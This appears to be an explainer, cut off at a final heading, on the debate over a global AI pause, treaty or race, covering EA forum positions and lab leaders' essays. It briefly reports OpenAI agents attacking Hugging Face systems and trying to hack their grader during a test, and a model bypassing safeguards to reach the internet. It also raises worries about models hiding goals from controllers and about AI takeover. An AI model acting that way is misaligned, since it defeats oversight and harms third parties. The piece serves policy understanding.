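# Global AI Treaty or Continued Race: The Debate among Effective Altruists and Frontier AI Companies

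## What are the options, and who is arguing about them?

The people debating a global AI treaty mostly agree about the danger. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and AI risk is one of its main causes. Many effective altruists, and many people at the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), believe that superintelligence could end in catastrophe, even human extinction. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some want states to agree on limits. Others doubt that states would reach an agreement in time or keep to it, or that its benefits would outweigh its downsides, and want the most careful developers to stay ahead of the rest.

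Some industry leaders share the fear. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in September 2026, and that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. By November, Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #194*.

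People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what to do. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten is read by many effective altruists, summed up a 2023 forum debate in his post *Pause For Thought*. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse. To choose, a person also needs a view on what other developers would do if one stopped, and on what the world would lose by waiting.

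People who share the premise can still disagree widely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks the harm from regulating too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating too little.

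### The people in the debate

Much of the argument takes place on blogs, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI whose community overlaps with EA. Alexander, Mowshowitz and Grace are all part of this wider community. It is also connected to funders, the largest of which is Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), and to research and advice groups such as 80,000 Hours, METR and Redwood Research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, is among the most pessimistic organisations in the field and has drafted an international agreement to halt development.

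Pause campaigners take their case to the public. PauseAI is the biggest activist group. The movement draws small crowds. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came to the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter for a pause in 2023, campaigns through statements and lobbying.

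The most prominent lab leaders in this debate are Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In July 2026, 1,224 of their employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted mechanisms for future coordination and did not call for a change of pace now.

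These groups overlap and even share office space. Mox, a San Francisco coworking space for effective altruists and LessWrong's "rationalists", houses AI safety work, Alexander's meetups and the running of his grants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026). Warnings as stark as the protesters' also come from inside Anthropic. Martin reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, echoed a former colleague's warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade.

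No group has a single view, either. Grace wrote her post because she kept disagreeing with the people around her about stopping AI. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, another LessWrong author who had advocated a pause describes becoming more wary of one during a conversation.

### What a slowdown would slow

Developers build a large AI model in stages. The longest and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic capabilities from a huge dataset, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Further training then shapes how the model behaves. Running the finished model for users is a separate activity called inference. Proposals for a slowdown mainly target training. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains that if governments banned more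 powerful models tomorrow, people would still have ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they are.

Compute, the chips and processing time used for training and inference, matters to treaty designers because they can count it. According to Astral Codex Ten, there was some agreement in the 2023 debate that a successful pause would require governments to ban frontier models, such as those needing more training compute than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Smaller models would stay legal, perhaps under a regulator like the one that approves medicines.

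Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In one failure of alignment, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), nobody had asked for these attacks, they had nothing to do with the task, and the agents also tried to hack into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but the agents did the wrong thing skilfully, which is why people worry about AI systems becoming more capable without becoming better aligned.

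Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes its full form, in which the cycle runs without human involvement. Each generation could then shorten the work on the next, leaving safety researchers less time to study each model before it is replaced. Amodei thinks the process has begun across the industry and gives it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

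### Six options

The proposals form a rough scale, from no coordination to agreement among most of the world's states.

| Option | Who must act | What stops | What ends the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | Nobody | Nothing, unless a company chooses to brake | There is none to end |
| Race led by careful developers | The most safety-minded labs | Nothing at first; later the leaders' own capability work, while they spend their lead on alignment | A rival about to draw level |
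| Unilateral slowdown | One company or one state | Whatever it chooses, from one training run to everything | Its own judgement |
| Coordinated pacing | The frontier labs, probably with government backing | Growth beyond an agreed speed or level; training goes on | A waiting period runs out, or safety work reaches a milestone |
| Mutual pause | All the leading labs, or the United States and China | Training of more capable models | An agreed date or agreed safety conditions |
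| Treaty-backed halt | Every state able to train frontier models | Training above a set threshold | Stated conditions, with no fixed date |

An unrestrained race is close to present practice, in which the public trusts companies to slow down when AI gets dangerous. Companies sometimes do, but every week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would make AI safer. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, 80,000 Hours notes. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

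Alexander calls the race led by careful developers Plan C. He would prefer Plan A, a global pause, but wants to keep Plan C available in case no pause happens. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticizes Plan C. In his account, the good companies accelerate, build dangerous AI with as much lead time as they can get, work on its safety, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik (2026) argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, because in both the good side speeds up to stay ahead of the bad.

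Amodei uses Anthropic's phrase "race to the top" to mean getting rivals to copy safety practices by competing for staff, customers and reputation. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz sees this as the strategy's weak point, and says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top.

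Anthropic and OpenAI have already slowed down unilaterally, on terms they set themselves and can change. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and will wait longer if security and safety measures are not good enough by then. Its smaller research projects continued. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

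A far more drastic form is "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Alexander opposes making it the main strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defends it, arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. SURA also shows a limit of the scale, since a company might give up everything by acting alone but very little if all the companies acted together.

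Amodei defines pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. It does not mean halting training. One company can begin by admitting evaluators. Common limits would require labs in democratic countries to coordinate, which is legally awkward for competitors without government support. Global limits would also require authoritarian states to take part.

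The limits could be waiting periods or capability thresholds. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would instead have developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Waiting periods are easier to check, but they can run out before the safety work has succeeded. Philippe Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes Pachocki's idea but objects that voluntary limits reward companies and countries that ignore them.

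A mutual pause goes further, because it stops the training of more capable models. The protesters of March 2026 wanted each company to promise to stop AI research if every other company in the world did the same. Astral Codex Ten reported that Hassabis had informally agreed to something like this in principle, and that Anthropic had shown interest without committing itself. For a pause between states, Alexander imagines red lines that would trigger it and green lines, which are control schemes the parties would need to see working before they wound it down.

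A pause that ends when green lines are met is hard to distinguish from a halt, which also ends on conditions rather than on a date. Campaigners tend to call both a "pause". A treaty adds legal force and wider membership. PauseAI asks for an international pause, enforced by a treaty that China signs. People also disagree about whether such a stop would ever end. Grace considers the risk of an extremely long stop low because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology.

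### Stopping alone and stopping together

Opponents of a mutual pause often argue against a unilateral one instead. Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, satirizes this habit in a dialogue. A Supporter wants America to negotiate a pause with China that both sides can check and enforce. An Opponent answers that America cannot pause unilaterally, because China would race ahead. The Supporter asks whether he actually worries that China would refuse, that it would cheat, or that the world would lose the benefits of AI, and answers each concern. The Opponent still keeps denouncing unilateral pauses.

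The mistake is one of logic. Write V(a, b) for how well things go for America when America does a and China does b. The Opponent's case, if it succeeds, shows that

V(stop, race) < V(race, race).

The Supporter claims that

V(stop, stop) > V(race, race).

Stopping alone can be bad for an AI company even if all the companies would be better off stopping together. Both are true by definition in a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position. So an objection to stopping alone does not answer a proposal to stop together, and can even be a reason for one. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the employees behind "Pacing the Frontier" wanted international coordination because no company or country can slow things down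 alone.

The prisoner's dilemma also raises a better objection. Each side does best by racing while the other stops, so a promise alone binds neither. If China signed and then cheated, America would be stopping alone without knowing it. The complaint about unilateral pauses therefore applies to a treaty too, unless each party can verify that the other has stopped. Alexander's Supporter grants that this worry is serious and wants to debate it.

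Some readers who replied on Astral Codex Ten called the dialogue a strawman, and one of them found a real gap in it. America can only ask for a mutual pause, and if China refuses, America must still choose between pausing alone and carrying on. This reader suspected that supporters would pause anyway, given slogans such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book of that title, rejects this idea in the book. Alexander quotes him as saying that the goal is not for one country to cease research and fall behind. The slogan doesn't mention that the pause should be mutual, which probably explains much of the confusion.

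Alexander's claim that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" applies to the campaigners he quotes, who were talking about countries, but not to SURA, which by November had enough support for him to write against it. That month Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development "with urgency", and the words VOA quotes include no condition about China.

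The objection about China is also weaker when one company stops than when a whole country does. If one American lab stops, its American rivals carry on, and much of the national lead survives. Defenders of a lab stopping alone have to answer a different worry, that the labs still running would be the less careful ones.

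## How did effective altruists come to debate a pause?

Until 2022, effective altruists seldom tried to slow AI down, and one of the main reasons was the fear of leaving it to less careful developers. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022), Alexander wrote that many people in AI safety believed the best hope of avoiding catastrophe was to delay superintelligence until someone knew how to align it, yet they were on friendly terms with the companies trying to build it. He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as a single "fossil fuel community" whose members all went to the same parties.

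The effective altruist movement and the frontier AI companies developed together. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was an early advocate of AI safety and had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. The press introduced OpenAI as Elon Musk's attempt to stop AI from destroying the world. Safety researchers then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and according to Alexander, most of the $580 million it raised came from rationalists and effective altruists.

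### Why slowing AI seemed hopeless or harmful

Alexander thought that if activists had shamed AI companies the way climate campaigners shame oil companies, they would have done the most damage to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, because those companies were the most responsive to shaming. If they slowed down, Facebook or Salesforce would take the lead. He illustrated the choice with invented dates, asking whether people would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044. Regulation could slow every American company at once, but it would not bind China, which in his example might build superintelligence in 2048.

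Alexander's argument depends on the dates. He admitted that if they were really 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might produce alignment methods so good that even sceptics would pay attention. So he had shown only that a short delay is a bad trade when it lets a much more careless developer take the lead. He also told AI policy researchers that an agreement with China sounded really hard. They asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

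Effective altruists also risked losing a good relationship if they opposed the companies, which paid for safety teams, gave them the latest models and listened to proposals for common safety rules. The movement needed recruits from the wider AI field too, and people who liked AI research might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Alexander found the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

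### Grace's answers

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, answered these arguments and others she had heard from friends. She mainly objected to a double standard, in which people who had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence refused to consider stopping a dangerous one because that would mean coordinating too many people.

She argued that people often hold back valuable technologies, which some of her friends thought impossible. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning anywhere, and as far as she knew, governments had never explicitly coordinated to avoid it. But many people expect AI to give one country the chance to overtake all the others, and few of the technologies in her examples offered that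 chance.

She suspected that people imagined a slowdown as either terrorism or a utopian global agreement, so she listed more ordinary methods. Researchers can refuse to work on dangerous projects, funders can move money from building large models to understanding them, and labs can agree in advance when to stop a line of research. Coordination doesn't always need a treaty. People around the world avoid eating sand without one, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If AI is likely to kill the people who build it, good information might be enough to persuade most of them not to.

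Grace responded most carefully to the fear of losing an arms race. She compared three games in which each of two players either builds, which uses up one unit, or passes. In an arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In a suicide race, if either player builds, everything is destroyed and both lose ten units. In a "safety-or-suicide race", building destroys everything half the time and otherwise has the same result as in the arms race. One player's expected gains are as follows.

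| Other player | This player | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes | Builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Builds | Passes | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, a player does better by building, no matter what the other does. In the suicide race, a player always does better by passing. In the safety-or-suicide race, each player does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to build if each expects the other to pass.

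Which game the players are in depends on p, the chance of disaster. Compared with passing, building gains a player 9 − 20p units if the other passes and 9 − 10p if the other builds. With these payoffs, a player should always build if p is below 45%, never build if p is above 90%, and copy the other in between. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up. The players can only act on their own estimates of p, so two governments that put the risk at 5% will both build even if the true figure is 95%.

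So it matters whether people can be persuaded, and Grace was hopeful that they could. In surveys, the median machine learning researcher seemed to put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%, and she did not remember ever having trouble discussing the risk with strangers, including Uber drivers. She guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence. That guess now looks too optimistic, because by 2026 several of those leaders shared the fear but their companies had slowed down only a little.

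Racing may not be the best choice even against a reckless rival. In one of Grace's spreadsheet models, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. A player who puts all their effort into safety has no chance of finishing first, but this is still the best choice in the model because half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival, who then wins more safely. Grace called her models flawed, and this result depends heavily on the 50% assumption, since a rival who ignored the safety research would gain nothing from it.

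She rejected the idea that asking for caution would betray friends in the labs. Many of those friends feared the technology themselves, she argued, and none of them had a right to endanger the world. She thought even a delay of a year or two would be worthwhile, because safety researchers would get more done and politics might change. She was not worried that regulators would be ignorant, since people slow down industries they don't understand every day. She was less sure how to answer people who thought fast progress was safer, for instance because safety researchers learn more from advanced models. She tentatively guessed that slowing AI was a good idea, and she was confident that it deserved more thought.

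### The open letter

Three months later the idea reached the public through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if they didn't act quickly. Labs and independent experts would spend the time writing shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. OpenAI had written that at some point the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they used, and the institute said that point had come.

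The letter did not explain how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute suggested using the total compute used in training as a proxy. It also argued that six months was too short for foreign rivals to catch up, but admitted that the governance changes it wanted would take longer than that. It hoped the pause would channel political will towards those changes.

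Musk signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. The Decoder also counted three DeepMind researchers among the signers. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had collected 27,565 signatures.

Almost none of the early signers in *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) had signed with much hope that the labs would stop for six months, and some did not even think a pause was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". The signers wanted to get attention from the public and regulators, or to give companies an excuse for being careful. Struckman and Kupiec were students writing for a university course, and their sample was small and self-selected: they emailed 143 signers, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. But Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at UC Irvine who signed on the first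 day, similarly told Shani Murray that he doubted anyone could implement a real pause worldwide and valued the letter for raising awareness.

Nobody paused after the letter, and MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) treated this as too obvious to need explaining. But the idea of international control had spread, and in May 2023 OpenAI's own leaders had proposed an international agency to oversee superintelligence.

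### Five positions on the EA Forum

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate week on the EA Forum about an AI pause, inviting researchers, forecasters and activists. David Manheim, a policy researcher, wrote the framing post, *What's in a Pause?* (2023), in which he asked what a moratorium would include, when and how it would work, and what the next steps were. Most participants posted their own case and did not engage much with the others. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sorted their views into five positions.

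The open letter had asked for what Alexander called a simple pause, in which the labs stop for a fixed time. The organisers could not find anyone to defend it, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Alexander thought they had signed a watered-down compromise to show support for other policies. Labs would probably need six months to prepare their next big models anyway, so the pause might change nothing. If it did slow development, the careful labs would be the most likely to obey it and would fall behind the rest. Better chips would also build up during the pause and could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards, a problem known as overhang. The pause would give alignment researchers six more months, but with only weak models to study.

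Supporters of a surgical pause would wait until developers were about to build dangerous AI, when researchers would have the most useful models to experiment on. The leader would then stop for almost as long as the nearest rival needed to catch up. If China were two years behind, Alexander wrote, the right length would be 1.9999 years. Using a lead for safety work is called burning the lead. The main defender in the debate was an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab, who argued for "conditional" pauses. One leading lab could carry out such a pause alone, and both OpenAI and DeepMind had promised something like it. But nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead really is, so a lab could pause too late, or overestimate its lead and lose it.

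Manheim himself wanted a regulatory pause until governments had set up an agency to take over. The agency, modelled on the medicines regulator, would let small models through quickly and test frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking computers or copying themselves. Countries that refused to cooperate could lose access to chips. Alexander expected the regulators to be far too cautious, as he thought they were with medicines, where approval is so expensive that patients die waiting. People who think AI might kill everyone may accept that much caution. But the agency would fail if an AI could behave well during the tests and badly afterwards.

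A total stop avoids that problem because no new frontier model gets tested at all. Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended it, arguing that researchers had little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI safe and would have very little time to find out once it existed. But a total stop has to become stricter over time, because training methods get more efficient and computers get faster. One day people may be able to train a dangerous model on a laptop, and governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or abandon the stop. Alexander thought a total stop might still gain a few decades.

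Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She thought a global pause was unlikely to achieve its goals, and that even a successful one would do more harm than good because enforcing it would risk permanent tyranny. She expected the least careful researchers to work remotely for labs in countries that had not paused. Labs that obeyed the law would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and safety researchers would need government approval for their experiments. She also thought alignment was going fairly well, since developers had already taught language models to refuse harmful requests.

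Her post, *AI pause will likely backfire*, prompted most of the week's substantive debate. Manheim commented that nobody was proposing to stop and then lift all limits, the case in which a sudden jump was most likely. He also accused her of assuming, without argument, that international arms control would fail. Another commenter, Gerald Monroe, defended that assumption by arguing that many countries had built nuclear weapons despite the danger. Manheim answered that fewer had done so than would have without treaties, and that the world had successfully banned human cloning and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

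### What changed Manheim's mind

At the end of the week, Manheim wrote an account of the debate, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He was most surprised by how misleading the terms were. Many opponents had attacked something different from what supporters wanted. He had not expected to meet people who thought AI would be aligned by default, or others who wanted to go back to a time before GPT-4 for safety reasons. Monroe convinced him that a full moratorium was harder than he had claimed, but he still thought it was possible because countries would want to preserve the status quo. Another participant, Matthew Barnett, mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade.

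He took from Belrose the idea that the vast majority of the differences were about predictions, not values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause. He thought most of those who expected it to go badly were open to evidence that a specific system was safe. He found this encouraging because evidence would keep arriving, and people who looked at it honestly should eventually agree.

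More evidence may not settle the debate. Both sides knew that developers could make chatbots polite. Belrose counted this as progress on alignment, while critics such as Steven Byrnes thought a model might learn to please the people who controlled it and secretly keep other goals. Both theories predict polite chatbots, so seeing more of them will not show which is right. Some of the disagreement is also about values. Grace had noticed that a delay would do little harm to future generations but could deprive people alive today of their chance of a much longer life, so two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to wait.

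Alexander, who a year earlier had seen little case for opposing the labs, was now also willing to consider a surgical or regulatory pause. He wanted a strong pause if other countries joined, and otherwise one weak enough that America wouldn't fall behind hostile countries. He also argued that doubts about China were a poor reason not to start negotiating, because America could refuse to sign until enough other countries had agreed.

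### Karnofsky's compromise

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave his own view that autumn in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). He began by disclosing that he was married to the president of Anthropic and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and on something like the current path.

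He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a global pause on general improvements in AI, the most useful hardware for large training runs, and new algorithms that could contribute to those improvements. Developers could resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would stop again before going beyond that point. He found it plausible that this cycle of pausing and resuming should take decades.

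He was much less sure about campaigning for it, because campaigners might get only a partial pause. Governments might ban large training runs but let chips and algorithms keep improving, which could make progress extremely fast once the ban ended. Or they might write rules so weak that only people worried about the risks would follow them. He thought an American law against training runs above a compute threshold would probably be good if it had broad public support and lasted until scientists could put limits on the risks. He thought an executive order would be bad if it was patchily enforced and the next government was likely to overturn it. He had low confidence in both judgments.

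Karnofsky thought a responsible scaling policy was achievable. Under such a policy, a company promises to pause if its models become dangerous before it has adequate protections. People who think the danger is remote can support this promise because they don't expect the company ever to have to pause. Karnofsky hoped the policies would create wide agreement that some conditions would justify a pause, and that governments could then turn that agreement into law. He added that the policies were not enough on their own, and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

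One reader had very similar views on the danger, and wondered how much his conflicts of interest explained his support for company policies. Others complained that Anthropic's policy did not say how long a pause would last. His disclosed ties are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The more serious weakness is that a company can rewrite its own promises, as OpenAI reserved the right to do in 2025.

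### Campaigning and its costs

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, worried about how campaigning would affect the AI safety community. The community could become the group that knew the most about cutting-edge models, which would attract talented young researchers and provide competent people to run new institutions when the public demanded regulation. Or it could come to resemble the environmental movement, with more supporters but fewer experts. Campaigners would then exaggerate the risks of existing models and obstruct useful alignment research, much as some environmentalists block nuclear power, and the laws they won would be full of loopholes.

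Ngo had seen small signs of the second future. Someone in the community had told a friend of Ngo's, a machine learning researcher, that he was worse than Hitler, and some people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because they felt complicit. Ngo still thought that public advocacy for strong governance could be valuable, and asked campaigners to look for ways to reduce the harm. He blamed part of the change on people who had decided that technical work was hopeless. One reply gave a different explanation, that people now expected powerful AI sooner and so thought the technical work was less likely to be finished in time.

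Holly Elmore made the opposite case in the debate. Effective altruists had long worked with companies and regulators and felt less confident about protests and advertisements. Elmore thought they were neglecting their best opportunity, because the public in most Western countries disliked AI and wanted to stop it, and public opinion has a lot of influence in a democracy. She was already leading protests outside Meta's office in San Francisco. After reading Alexander's summary, she told him that his distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory one relied too much on the opponents' views. She said most public advocates of a pause, herself included, wanted a long one. It would give alignment research and regulation time to work, and if alignment turned out to be impossible, people would at least still be alive.

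Ngo and Elmore could both be right, since the same protest can win over voters and put off researchers. Neither had much evidence about the size of these effects. Ngo's fear matters most if alignment researchers can solve the problem in the time they have, because losing talented people would then do a lot of damage. If they can't, somebody has to stop the labs, which takes the kind of public support Elmore was trying to build.

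## Why do some hold that careful developers should stay ahead?

The 2023 debate was mostly about whether a pause would work. Many people who doubted it had a plan of their own, which was to keep careful developers in democratic countries ahead of everyone else. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whatever any one company or country decides.
2. Whoever leads in AI will gain decisive influence over the rest of the world.
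3. It would be very bad for an authoritarian government to have that influence.
4. A developer with a lead has time to make its AI safe.
5. Therefore, careful developers in democracies should take the lead and keep it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to align superintelligence, and had roots in effective altruism, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The essay predicted that AI could match people at complex knowledge work as soon as 2027. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argued that superintelligence was a matter of national security and that the United States had to win. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an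 investment fund with the same thesis.

Amodei developed a similar strategy over several essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mainly about the benefits of AI, but it also describes a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) argues for keeping advanced chips out of China, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) discusses authoritarian AI at length. His first call for the industry to slow down came in September 2026.

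Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called the coalition strategy a delusion in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He later divided the AI safety community into two camps, one of which wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it considers superintelligence inevitable. Someone who shared his post on the EA Forum, as *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, concluded "with dismay" that most of EA, and the vast majority of its money and influence, was in the racing camp. This was a personal impression, and they asked readers for counterexamples.

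### Would somebody build it anyway?

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the method for building powerful AI was so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. He expected authoritarian countries to continue even if every company in the democracies held back, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement.

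Amodei has good grounds for saying that no single company could stop AI. A year earlier, he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that three to five American companies and one in China could build models at or near the frontier. It is harder to show that no group of countries could stop AI, and his own proposals give a reason to doubt it. He calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and thinks democracies can delay China for a few years by refusing to sell them to it. If a few countries control something that every developer needs, AI isn't inevitable just because the method for building it is simple. China will probably make competitive chips eventually, but Amodei told ChinaTalk that this could take 10 to 15 years.

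One reader raised a related doubt in *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, asking how anyone knew that rivals would refuse a slowdown if a coalition of countries seriously bargained for one. The reader also suggested that training powerful AI would still take a lot of resources, which would make the training easy to observe and disrupt.

Amodei made an exception for biological weapons, where he thought countries had some chance of agreeing on global restraint because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. He had also told ChinaTalk that truly compelling evidence of danger might change how the two superpowers behaved. So his prediction that somebody will build powerful AI becomes less certain if governments come to fear AI as much as he does.

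### What would a lead be worth?

Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died.

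Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead equals about twenty years of ordinary progress, which is close to the coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. A seven-month lead, roughly what American labs have over Chinese ones, equals about six years. So the Gulf War is a good analogy only if the lead is long or progress speeds up much more than tenfold. Aschenbrenner thought progress might speed up that much. He wrote that if AI improved itself very quickly, a lead of a few months could be decisive, for instance because the leader could shut down the other side's forces by hacking them.

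Aschenbrenner thought a superintelligent adversary could probably defeat the nuclear deterrent of a country that had fallen behind in AI by finding its submarines, sabotaging its missiles and shooting down any it launched. Amodei was less certain that deterrence would fail, but considered the stakes too high to rely on it. He also worried that the leader could use each generation of AI to build the next and become very hard to catch.

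In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead seldom say what China would be ahead in. He agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues. But America might have the best model while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Even with a better model, a country needs minerals, energy, factories and engineers to build a fleet of drones. He thinks people should worry about specific gaps, such as an ability to launch cyberattacks that the other side can't detect or recover from, and should ask whether each gap would last beyond the next model release.

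Aschenbrenner expected robots to do the factory work too, so Bauschard's objection is strongest for the early years, before those robots exist. It is therefore most effective against the claim that a lead of a few months matters.

Some effective altruists who study international relations doubt that better technology wins wars as reliably as the Gulf War suggests. America had far better weapons than the Taliban and still left Afghanistan in 2021, because governments put only part of their strength into most wars. This is a weak reply to Aschenbrenner, who feared a conflict in which one side could disarm the other completely. The critics' better argument is that a government that treats all progress in AI as a threat to national security gives its rivals a reason to do the same. It could instead single out the most dangerous developments, such as the release of very capable models that anyone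 can download. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the critics thought Americans worried too much about where it came from and too little about its open release.

A large lead can also endanger the country that has it. Bauschard cites a warning by the research group FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI if it believed American companies were close to a lasting advantage. He writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. Aschenbrenner also expected "tremendous" incentives for a first strike. A rival would risk more to prevent a more decisive lead, so anyone who accepts the Gulf War analogy should also worry about what China would do as it fell behind.

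### The fear of authoritarian AI

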